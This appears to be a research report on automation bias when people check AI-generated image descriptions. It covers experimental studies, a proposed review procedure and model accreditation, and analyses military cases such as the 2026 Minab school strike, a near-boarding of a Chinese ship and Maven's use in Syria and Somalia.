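| Aid's accuracy | Qualified group: false alarms rejected | Qualified group: missed targets found | General group: false alarms rejected | General group: missed targets found |
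|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 94% | 66% | 78% | 48% |
| 80% | 97% | 67% | 74% | 43% |
| 90% | 89% | 52% | 64% | 37% |

People mostly noticed fewer of the aid's errors as the aid got better, but the evidence is mixed. In the qualified group, people rejected significantly fewer false alarms with the 95% accurate aid than with the 50% accurate aid. In the general group, the decline could be due to chance. When Matzen and colleagues made two thirds of the errors false alarms, the trend reversed, and participants rejected 58% of false alarms with the 70% aid and 89% with the 90% aid. Some of these percentages are based on very few images, because each person in the qualified group who used the 90% aid saw only four false alarms and four misses.

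The evidence that missed targets are harder to catch than false alarms is much firmer, because this result held in all four experiments. A reviewer has to search the whole image to find a target that has no box around it. The aid also seems to have discouraged searching. The qualified group found 52% to 67% of the targets that the aid missed at these three accuracy levels, whereas people with no aid found 74% of all targets.

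A more accurate aid can still let fewer errors through, even if people notice a smaller share of them. In the lists that contained only misses, the 70% aid missed 36 targets and participants found 48% of them, which left about 19. The 90% aid missed 12 and participants found 37%, which left about 8. If the error rate halves, the share that people overlook would have to double to cancel the gain. But reviewers may be less likely to catch any given error, such as an omitted launcher at the most important site, when they use the more accurate aid.

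Among participants who used the 50% aid, those who overestimated its accuracy answered correctly on 67% of the images where it was wrong, compared with 85% for those who judged its accuracy correctly. Trusting the aid too much may have made people careless, or they may have overestimated it because they were already careless and noticed fewer of its errors.

### Cooling towers and expertise

The Sandia team also tested a task closer to an inspector's work. Participants looked for the curved cooling towers of power plants in ordinary photographs that also showed smokestacks, windmills and plumes of steam. The simulated aid was right 80% of the time. The study included online participants, whom the researchers called novices, and a small number of nuclear fuel experts from the laboratory.

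Gastelum and colleagues found that correct boxes helped both novices and experts. Novices were more likely to misjudge an image with wrong advice than with no advice, while experts did no worse. The experts were still better at rejecting false alarms than at finding missed towers.

The benefit of a weak aid was also less general than the letter search suggests. Slides by Gastelum, Divis and colleagues (2021), *User Performance Differences in Domain-General and Domain-Specific Interactions with ML*, show that participants were less accurate with the aid on photographs with no cooling tower. The project's final report, *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models* by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, adds that novices relied on the aid more than experts did for the hardest images. *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General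 Tasks* (2022) therefore recommends testing an aid in the setting where people will use it.

The expert result is encouraging for trained imagery analysts, but it comes from a small case study with one kind of object. Gastelum and colleagues also warn that experts may decide more like novices when they assess unfamiliar equipment. For example, an analyst who has studied airfields in optical images for ten years could be close to a novice when reading a radar image of a shipyard.

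None of these experiments used real model output, overhead images or written descriptions. Most participants also had little reason to try hard. Matzen and colleagues paid two dollars for the task, and in the first experiment they excluded 21 people, more than a third of the participants, mainly for clicking at random.

### Explanations and displayed confidence

Vision-language models often give reasons for their answers. Several experiments suggest that reasons can make a wrong answer more persuasive, although they might also help a reviewer.

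Stites, Howell and Baxley (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*, tested 14 Sandia professionals whose job is to decide whether documents contain classified information. The professionals read 24 excerpts of about a paragraph each, some with a verdict suggested by software. When the software wrongly labeled a classified excerpt "unclassified" and gave highlighted terms and a score as support, their accuracy on classified excerpts was 25% lower than with no suggestion. A wrong verdict with no explanation caused no significant drop. However, the two kinds of verdict supposedly came from different kinds of software, so the explanation may not be the only reason for the difference.

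In a second test, seven professionals read full documents and could consult an interactive copy of the classification rules. Correct suggestions doubled their accuracy on classified documents, and wrong ones made no clear difference. They were more confident when they agreed with a wrong suggestion than when they correctly rejected one, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had been misled.

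*Sage Advice?*, a study of spam filtering by Stites, Nyre-Yu and colleagues, also found that people were more likely to accept a model's miss when it came with more explanation. People caught more of the false alarms from a more accurate model, which is further reason to doubt that better aids always make people less careful.

In a study closer to imagery work, *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), drones explained their decisions to the people supervising them. Online participants understood 62.5% of the mission's status correctly when the drones decided correctly, but only 23% when they made a mistake. Five domain experts also accepted the drones' action in the scenario with a mistake, and believed that a person was in the scene when no one was. The researchers concluded that explanations had made automation bias worse, and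 suspected that time pressure had added to it.

The way software displays uncertainty can also change what people do. *When Does Seeing Become Believing?* (Matzen, 2022) describes an experiment in which participants saw the chance that a wildfire would burn down an imaginary house, decided whether to leave, and earned real money according to the outcome. More of them left when they saw the probability as a grid of icons than when they saw the same probability in numbers, and more left when the icons were houses instead of squares. This suggests that reviewers could make different decisions depending on whether they see a model's score as a shaded box or a printed percentage, though the study did not involve model scores on images.

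Matzen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people followed a model more often when it displayed high confidence. Many vision-language models state high confidence whether or not they are right. Showing reviewers the model's stated confidence could therefore make them check less when the model is wrong.

### How common is automation bias?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each partly or fully obscured aircraft. They then usually received advice from a supposed algorithm or human analyst, and this advice was sometimes wrong. It led them to change their answer 23% of the time.

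People moderately familiar with AI relied on the algorithm most. Their estimated chance of changing an answer peaked at 29%, compared with 19% for the least familiar and 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to overrate it.

The experiment measures reliance better than bias, because it counted a change of answer the same whether the advice was right or wrong. In the practice rounds, participants identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, hardly better than guessing between two options. Following advice is reasonable for someone who would otherwise guess. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for the low-ranking personnel who would do this task, but that argument is harder to accept for imagery analysts, who train to interpret what they see. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)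 lists the journal version of the study among its references on automation bias.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check sentences about companies' greenhouse gas emissions against tables on the same screen. Each sentence gave one figure "according to the AI", though the researchers had prepared the errors by hand. The table shows how often participants caught these errors.

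| Error in the sentence | Caught |
|---|---|
| A number with a spelling mistake, such as confused digits | 82% |
| A real number from the wrong year or category | 77% |
| A number that broke the rules for what counts as a correct figure | 31% |

The third kind of error was hard to catch even though the rules were on the screen. Wrongly labeling a building a "missile store" resembles that kind, because the building is where the description places it and the error is in the model's inference about it. A count of "three ships" for an image that shows nine is closer to the first kind, since a reviewer can find the error by comparing the description with the image.

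Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a sentence. They missed more errors than the others but rejected fewer correct sentences. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared after controlling for participants' characteristics and the time they took. Requiring reviewers to justify each correction could likewise reduce both unnecessary and necessary changes. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. Participants with less favourable attitudes to AI were more accurate, mainly because they missed fewer errors.

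Experiments with online workers probably overstate how often professionals accept errors. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four that did not, domain experts did tasks that fitted their work, and studies that found bias under similar conditions reported much weaker effects. But some wrong suggestions still misled the professional document classifiers at Sandia, who were doing a version of their own task.

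Training may help professionals check more effectively. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) reports that government intelligence analysts got better at telling real photographs from generated ones after a 30-minute remote course. The course taught them to look for signs such as malformed text and inconsistent shadows, and not to rely on any single sign. Checking a description against an image is a different skill, but the result suggests that short training can improve a specific kind of checking.

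### Why prose may be harder to check than a box

An early Sandia experiment, described in Gastelum (2020), compared several ways of showing a model's output during a letter search. Participants saw a box, a heat map or a mask on the image or, beside it, a chart or a line of text such as "The target is in the top left quadrant". Marks on the image generally improved accuracy and speed more than output beside it.

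That sentence at least narrowed the search to one quarter of the image. A vision-language model might write only "Two launchers stand near the treeline." If no launchers are there, the reviewer has to search the entire treeline before rejecting the claim, which takes as much work as searching for a target that an aid missed. A false alarm in prose may therefore be about as hard to catch as a missed target, though the Sandia experiments did not test this.

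Omissions may also be harder to notice in prose. If a detector boxes only two of three adjacent vehicles, the reviewer can see that the third is unmarked, but if a sentence mentions only two, nothing on the image draws attention to the third. Prose also combines claims, so a reviewer who confirms that a building is 60 metres long and has wide doors may accept "missile store" because the rest of the sentence was right. The experiments on explanations make this plausible, but they used highlighted terms, scores and other material rather than descriptions of satellite images.

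Prose can convey useful information that a bounding box cannot, such as that haze covers half the runway or that a vehicle might be a decoy. Researchers could test which format is safer by showing trained analysts the same errors in both formats and comparing how many they catch in each.

### A review procedure

Suppose a model writes about an airfield: "Two launchers stand on the northern apron beside a fuel truck. There are no other vehicles, and the unit appears ready to move." A reviewer could check this description using the six steps below. Experiments indirectly support most of the steps, but none of the studies above tested the whole procedure.

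The reviewer first looks at the image without the model's text and notes what is visible, perhaps two long vehicles, a truck and a shape under netting. The best evidence for this step comes from Sandia, where people who had the aid found fewer of the targets it missed than people who had no aid. Horowitz and Kahn's participants answered before they saw any advice and mostly kept their answers, but this doesn't show that the order matters, because no group saw the advice first. Analysts can't do this step for every tile when the software is meant to reduce how many they look at, but a team could reserve it for important sites and a random sample of the rest.

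**Each claim should have a marked location.** The model should draw a box for each launcher and for the truck. Reviewers rejected boxed false alarms at high rates, which supports this step, as does Gastelum's comparison of displays. "Ready to move" has no location, so the reviewer has to look for visible evidence of it, such as crews near the vehicles or covers removed from them. If there is none, the report should omit the phrase. Models often misplace boxes, so when a box is empty the reviewer should look nearby before rejecting the claim. A wrong box can also distract people. In Gastelum's experiment, accuracy was about 68% when the aid marked a lookalike and the real target was elsewhere, compared with 71% without an aid.

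"There are no other vehicles" is the hardest claim to check because it covers the whole airfield. To find anything the model omitted, the reviewer can divide the image into a grid and check each square, including the one with the shape under the netting.

Specific instructions seem to work better here than warnings. When Matzen and colleagues told people that correctly identifying images without a target was the most important part of the task, people searched the unboxed images longer. With the 70% aid, they found 51% of the missed targets, compared with 28% for people told that all images mattered equally. Warning people to look out for misses did not help; they found 30%. Matzen and colleagues cite a similar result from cancer screening, where warning people about the drawbacks of computer marks had little effect but telling them not to use the marks helped. An instruction such as "search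 every square that the model marked empty" is therefore a better choice than a reminder that the model makes mistakes.

Gastelum and colleagues recommend setting detectors to produce more false alarms and fewer misses, since people reject false alarms more easily than they notice misses. But users may start to ignore a system that raises too many false alarms. A vision-language model that answers in prose has no detection threshold for the user to set. A user could prompt it to list every possible launcher and mark the doubtful ones, but a team would have to test whether that reduced the number of missed launchers or only added invented ones.

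**Reviewers can compare the image with earlier images and other sources.** If the two long vehicles have stood in the same place since June, they are less likely to be a unit that is about to move. Earlier images can also correct errors that the current image alone would not reveal, as with the school at Minab. The evidence from experiments is limited. Wrong suggestions did not clearly harm the Sandia professionals' performance when they had full documents and an interactive guide, and Stites and colleagues suggest that the guide may have helped. This is no more than a reasonable guess, because there were only seven participants and several other things changed between the two tests.

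**Use a second reader.** Suppose one reader finds 52% of the objects a model omits. If a second reader is equally good and the two readers' failures are independent, together they will find:

1 − 0.48² = 77%

Two readers will probably find fewer, because some objects are hard for everyone. If half of the omitted objects are easy and half are hard, and a reader has a 90% chance of finding each easy one and a 14% chance of finding each hard one, a single reader still finds 52% on average. Two readers then find 99% of the easy objects and 26% of the hard ones, or 63% overall.

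The second reader should not see the model's text or the first reader's conclusion. Beck and colleagues point out that two people who have seen the same machine suggestion may agree because it influenced both of them. Their agreement can make the work look more accurate than it is. The second reader should also receive some images in which nobody reported anything. Gastelum and colleagues expect normal office procedure to catch many false alarms, because analysts pass positive findings to senior colleagues. But an image in which the model and the first reader both missed a launcher would never reach a senior colleague that way.

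**Label machine-written text.** A label doesn't ensure that anyone checks the text. Every sentence in the experiment by Beck and colleagues included the words "according to the AI", and participants still missed many errors. The label is useful later, when someone needs to trace a claim. If two reports repeat the same model output without saying so, a reader may think that two sources confirm the launchers. If the team later discovers a fault in the model, labels also show which reports to correct. Directive 203 already requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, and a label can supply part of that description:

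> A vision-language model drafted this description from one optical image taken at 10:40 on 4 December. An analyst confirmed two long vehicles and one truck on the northern apron, searched the rest of the airfield, and found a covered object that the model had not reported. The analyst also removed a statement about readiness because the image did not support it.

The label should also record the model's version and the exact question. "Reviewed by an analyst" would be much less informative, because it could mean that the analyst searched the whole airfield or only read the paragraph and found it convincing.

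A team can test its review procedure by adding a few cases with known errors to reviewers' normal work. Some should contain false claims and others omissions, because reviewers who catch one kind may still miss the other. The Sandia experiments suggest that these cases may also help keep reviewers alert. People using the 90% aid caught more of its errors when a larger share of those errors were false alarms, perhaps because false alarms were easy to notice and reminded people to keep checking.

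### NGA's accreditation of models

NGA wants to assess models before analysts and commanders rely on them. In 2024 it launched a pilot called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM), where GEOINT means geospatial intelligence. According to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*, NGA wanted a government standard for judging whether computer-vision models are robust and reliable enough for national security work. It also hoped the rest of the Defense Department would adopt the standard.

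Whitworth, then NGA's director, said that accreditation would provide a standardised evaluation framework, recognise good models and identify areas for improvement. He linked it to positive identification in targeting, where a mistake could force the United States or an alliance to apologise. The pilot was to cover traditional computer vision and generative AI, though Whitworth said it was more about large visual models than language models. His announcement gave no pass mark, test images or acceptable error rate, so it did not show how demanding the standard would be.

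Accreditation, like a calibration check, covers only one version of a model under the conditions tested, and an enemy may later use better decoys. A detector with a fixed list of categories is easier to accredit than a vision-language model because testers can measure its errors for each category. A vision-language model can write an unlimited number of different sentences. A small change in the question can also change what it reports, so testers would need to fix the wording of the questions or test many versions of each one.

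Accreditation also can't guarantee that any individual statement is true. An accredited model that wrote 5,000 statements a day and was wrong in 1% of them would produce 50 false statements a day. If reviewers caught between 52% and 89% of them, as the qualified group at Sandia did for missed targets and false alarms with the 90% aid, between 6 and 24 would remain each day.

Accreditation itself might make reviewers somewhat less careful. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people were about two percentage points more likely to change their answer after seeing an algorithm's advice if the algorithm was described as extensively tested and trained rather than still in testing. That effect is small, and trusting a well-tested model more is reasonable if the tests resemble the work. But the Sandia slides on cooling towers argue for testing the whole system's performance as well as the algorithm's.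 For NGA, that would mean giving analysts an accredited model's real output, with known errors in it, and counting how many of those errors reach the final report.

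## Wrong descriptions in military decisions

A false description of an image does harm only when someone acts on it. By then, the claim has usually passed through several documents, and most of the people who handled them never looked at the image.

### From a description to a strike

Suppose an analyst writes of the long building at the airfield: "About 60 metres long with wide doors, possibly a missile store. Low confidence; one image, taken in April 2023." A colleague adds the building to a database of military sites, which has fields for position, facility type and date of entry. The menu of types includes "missile storage" but not "possibly missile storage", so the colleague picks "missile storage". The entry now records an inference as a fact and gives the date of entry instead of the date of the image.

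Three years later, a planner searches the database for missile stores and adds the building to a list of proposed targets. The commander who approves the list sees a name, a type and coordinates. After the strike, an assessor compares images from before and after and reports "missile storage destroyed", although the images show only that a building collapsed. Anyone who looks up the site later will find it listed as a missile store in the database, the target list and the damage report, and may take these for three independent sources. If the original label had a 30% chance of being wrong, copying it into other documents does not reduce that chance.

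A careful analyst would write "possibly" in the database's remarks field, if it has one, but a planner who filters thousands of entries by type is unlikely to read it. A vision-language model may never write such a caveat, and a text chatbot that condenses ten reports into a paragraph may omit it.

American procedure includes several chances to catch such an error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives former military leaders' account of the process for fixed sites. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a target list that has grown over decades, and military lawyers examine it. Reviewers look at the targets again in the last day or two before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for computer vision to compare old and new satellite images. *The US military used AI to pick thousands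 of targets*, The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that target vetting, the step that tests the underlying intelligence, is optional. The image comparison happens only if a reviewer already has a doubt, and a clean database entry is unlikely to raise one.

### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) naval compound. NPR found in commercial satellite images that the attack had also hit a health clinic and other buildings, and Reuters reported signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in satellite imagery at Middlebury College, told NPR that the images showed "very precise targeting". A United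 Nations fact-finding mission later concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). So the missiles apparently hit the building that planners had chosen, but the planners were wrong about what it was.

Satellite images had shown the change of use for years. NPR dates the wall between the school and the base to some time between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016 and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) notes that an image from 1 December 2025 shows people standing in front of the walled-off school.

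The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the military's imagery was seven years old. The imagery's age can't be the whole explanation, though many accounts treat it that way, because a picture from about 2019 would have been taken after the wall, the entrances and the play area appeared. Either nobody compared it with an earlier picture, or people relied on the database label and did not study the picture closely.

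According to the Los Angeles Times account, one analyst did notice the changes and flagged them in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets. Colleagues reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

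Minab may also have received little attention because it was a naval site. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Iran's navy had not historically been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which focused on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea.

CNN's sources described a failure much closer to the strike. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three of them said that, for the sake of "expediency", people had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, though the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed the alerts. If that is right, the warnings reached the planners, who overrode them.

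### What is known about AI at Minab

None of these accounts describes a model misreading an image of the school. They do describe software playing a part in what happened after people had left an error in the record.

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises the fullest account, a Bloomberg report whose sources took part in the Pentagon's internal review. Military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility, and the Maven Smart System recommended it, among other sites, for attack on the first day. Some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The system had also cut the time needed to prepare lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

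Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, is an article in a partisan newsletter that repeats further details from Bloomberg. Its headline overstates its text, which describes AI as one of three failures. The article reports that some CENTCOM personnel had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

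This is hard to reconcile with CNN's report of ignored alerts. The alerts may have indicated only that an entry was old, while staff expected Maven to detect that it contradicted newer evidence, or they may have come from different software. The remedy depends on what happened, because a clear warning might have helped staff who had none, but more warnings would do little for staff who were already dismissing them.

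Claude's part is equally unclear. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Neither outlet says that Claude proposed the school. In March, the Times also reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data software were to blame.

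Albergotti's sources, speaking in the same month, blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs, not AI. Bloomberg's report six months later is compatible with their account. People failed to correct the record, and software then used it to recommend a target. The compound had probably been on CENTCOM's list for years, so planners might have chosen it without Maven's help.

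David Petraeus, the retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that person may have checked little, since people often accept a machine's output too readily. No one has published which part of Maven produced the recommendation, whether the optional vetting took place, or whether anyone asked for a comparison of old and new images.

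### The investigations and the death toll

An American official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been struck, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Within about a week, the first two phases of an internal review pointed to an accidental American strike based partly on outdated intelligence. A separate independent investigation delivered its findings to CENTCOM in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. An official said the later delay occurred because the failures went back years and needed further examination.

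President Trump first publicly blamed Iran for the attack. In May, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told a House committee that the attack "correlated" with an American strike, and in June Trump said that "mistakes are made" (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and Representative Jason Crow asked again in October. Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the report back until after the November elections. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

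The UN mission published its findings on 17 September. It had interviewed 73 people and used satellite images, photographs and video, but the American government did not answer its requests for information. The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed war crimes at Minab and in a strike the same day as Minab on a sports complex and residential area in the city of Lamerd. CENTCOM denies responsibility for the Lamerd strike. The mission's findings are not binding, and its standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's.

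Estimates of the death toll differ. In March, UN News (2026) quoted the mission's chair, Sara Hossain, as saying the strike had killed more than 168 people. An Associated Press video on Dailymotion gives a lower count by Airwars, a British organisation that records civilian casualties.

| Whose figure | Reported by | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, early March | NPR | 165 |
| Chair of the UN mission, March | UN News | More than 168 |
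| Iranian state media | The Korea Times | 168, most of them children |
| Iranian state media | KEYT | 168 children and 14 adults |
| Airwars | Dailymotion | 157, including 123 children |
| UN mission, September | EconoTimes | 157, including 123 children |

Iranian state media appear to have reported both 168 deaths in total and 182 deaths, made up of 168 children and 14 adults. One of these figures may be a garbled version of the other. The lower figure of 157 is better documented because it rests on identified victims, but the UN mission and Airwars may not have reached it independently, since their totals and counts of children are identical. SpaceWar's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) explains that the news agency AFP could not reach the site in March to verify the toll.

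### The Chinese ship

*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), a CNN story of 18 September carried by The Straits Times, reports that American forces prepared earlier in 2026 to intercept and board a Chinese vessel in the Middle East. American intelligence had indicated that the vessel was carrying components related to nuclear weapons. The forces dropped the plan when officials found that an analyst had relied on an AI chatbot, which had identified the cargo wrongly.

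The chatbot made a claim about the cargo, the analyst put it in an intelligence report, and the people preparing the operation apparently treated it as a finding of American intelligence. No image was involved, but a vision-language model's description of one could be passed along in the same way. CNN does not say whether the report mentioned the chatbot. If it did not, readers had no reason to ask what evidence a chatbot could have had about the ship's cargo.

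Someone found the mistake in time, though CNN doesn't report how. Both cases left time for a second look, since boarding a ship takes preparation and the building at Minab had stood on its site for years, but someone went back to the evidence only in the ship's case.

The story relies on four anonymous sources, one of whom called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CENTCOM did not immediately respond. CNN did not name the chatbot or say what the ship was really carrying, so outsiders can't tell whether the model invented the identification or drew a wrong conclusion from an ambiguous document.

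### Maven in Syria and Somalia

Maven's record before the Iran war is about object detectors. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, takes much of its evidence about where Maven was used from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Maven reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017.

The investigation's most detailed case is from Barisha in Syria, on the night in 2019 when American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most American surveillance was pointed at the compound. About 300 metres away, Maven's software detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men and took off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from work at an olive press.

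If this account is right, the detector correctly reported a vehicle. The mistake was to infer that the people in it were a threat, though the detection made that inference possible. A test that measured only whether Maven found vehicles would have scored the event as a success. The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

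For Somalia, the investigation's title says that the introduction of AI "saw increased civilian harm", while its subtitle says only that the analysis found no evidence that AI reduced harm. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes by declaring parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. More strikes under looser rules could raise the number of civilian deaths even without AI, so the subtitle's claim is easier to defend.

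Suppose that 20 strikes killed four civilians in the year before Maven and 60 strikes killed 12 in the year after. Deaths would have tripled, but the rate would have stayed at one death for every five strikes. Even a change in the rate would not show Maven's effect, because the looser rules also allowed strikes in riskier circumstances. To isolate that effect, researchers would need to compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes under the same rules that did not. The military keeps secret how many strikes Maven assisted in Iraq and Syria, and outsiders cannot make the comparison for Somalia without such information. The number of deaths is also disputed, as US Africa Command has for years acknowledged far fewer civilian deaths in Somalia than outside monitors count.

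Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts such as Afghanistan. Developers trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, but results from there deserve particular caution because false detections are least likely to come to light where there is little outside scrutiny.

### How people have misread images

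Human analysts made fatal errors of the same kind long before they had AI. A clear recent example is the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021. Analysts followed a white Toyota for about eight hours and thought the men with it were loading explosives. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation, and the containers probably held water. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force inspector general's review found no violation of the law but blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication.

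The analysts had live video, several observers and most of a day. They correctly saw containers and a car but misjudged what these meant. More footage did not correct this mistake, because they interpreted each new scene based on what they already believed.

The Minab case also resembles the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, which killed three people. The CIA tried to locate the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency from street addresses and chose the wrong building. Military databases still listed the embassy at its previous address. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that satellite images had shown no sign that the building was an embassy, and that an intelligence officer's doubts had not stopped the attack. Imagery could have corrected the database at Minab but not in Belgrade.

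These cases show what people get wrong, but not how often. Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 allow a rough comparison of rates. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%, and Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), which Air Force Times also carries, repeats these figures. They describe object detectors that are now more than two years old, and they don't show whether the remaining 40% were wrong labels or missed objects, or whether Maven and the analysts worked on the same images with the same time limit.

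### Does AI support reduce harm?

Albergotti argues that software can catch details that people miss. A human-led system missed a wall, a play area, a website and a business listing, all of them public. Software can go through far more material than a team of analysts, compare every new image of a site with the old ones, and search the internet for each address. Albergotti likens the debate to the one over self-driving cars, whose rare fatal accidents get more attention than the accidents they avoid. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine.

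This argument is strongest for software that casts doubt on targets people have already chosen. In the search for rare missile sites described earlier, most alerts were false, and each false alert could have led to a mistaken target. When software checks existing targets, a false alarm only leads to an extra review. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 listed targets are really civilian, and that a check flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. It flags 8 civilian sites and 99 military ones. More than nine in ten flags are mistaken, but by re-examining the 107 flagged sites, reviewers can remove 8 civilian sites from the list.

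For a place like Minab, such a check might not need a vision-language model. Ordinary software can compare the coordinates in a target database with a public map, and a connection between two databases would have delivered the analyst's 2019 note. A vision-language model would matter more for sites with no public listing, but the evidence that it would help there is weaker. The models tested so far have been poor at finding changes between two images, and in the Vals AI test one strong current model repeatedly marked the Minab school as a target.

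CENTCOM has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Erfan, citing Bloomberg, says that Palantir has added a feature to Maven that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. These are sensible changes, but neither report gives data on how many errors they catch. Reviewers could also become less careful if they assume that an unflagged target has been thoroughly checked.

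Software that proposes targets has a different effect, because it lets a force attack more of them. The expected number of strikes on wrongly identified sites is roughly:

wrong strikes = targets × share wrongly identified × share of those errors that reviewers miss

If 2% of 100 targets are wrong and reviewers miss a quarter of the errors, the expected number of wrong strikes is 0.5. If software halves the share of wrong targets to 1%, but the list grows to 1,000 and hurried reviewers miss half of the errors, the expected number is five, ten times as many. Klare reports that senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran and to help choose weapons. Erfan puts the number of targets struck in the first 24 hours at more than 1,000. Albergotti also acknowledges that automation could in the worst case make deadly errors at scale.

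Neither the Somalia investigation nor anything published about Iran shows the benefits that defenders can claim, such as a faster campaign ending a war sooner or better information letting a commander use fewer or smaller weapons. Both benefits are possible, but the Pentagon holds most of the data needed to find out. Meanwhile, the resources for human checking have shrunk. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the Minab site before the strike, and Erfan says that CENTCOM's team of such specialists had gone from ten people to one. Because staffing, speed and software are all changing together, it is impossible to say how much of the harm each caused.

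### The legal duty to verify

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but many governments and the International Committee of the Red Cross regard the duty as customary law, which binds every state, and the Pentagon's own law-of-war manual requires feasible precautions. Article 52 adds that in case of doubt, planners must presume that a building normally used by civilians, such as a school, is not in military use.

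"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A patrol under fire may have seconds to identify a vehicle. The planners of a strike on a fixed building have much longer, especially if the building has been on a list for years. Giving each of 1,000 fixed targets two hours of fresh review would take 2,000 hours, or one 40-hour week for 50 people. A force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day would struggle to argue that it could not have done this review beforehand.

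The UN mission found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military objective. In March, Human Rights Watch (2026) had said that the United States did not appear to have taken all feasible precautions, and called for a war crimes investigation. News reports differ on which crime the mission named. The Korea Times quotes a UN statement about launching indiscriminate attacks, while EconoTimes quotes the crime of "making a civilian object the object of an attack". Legally, an indiscriminate attack fails to distinguish civilian from military objects, whereas the second crime involves aiming an attack at a civilian object. The Pentagon's unpublished findings may help show what the planners knew or intended, which is a question for both charges.

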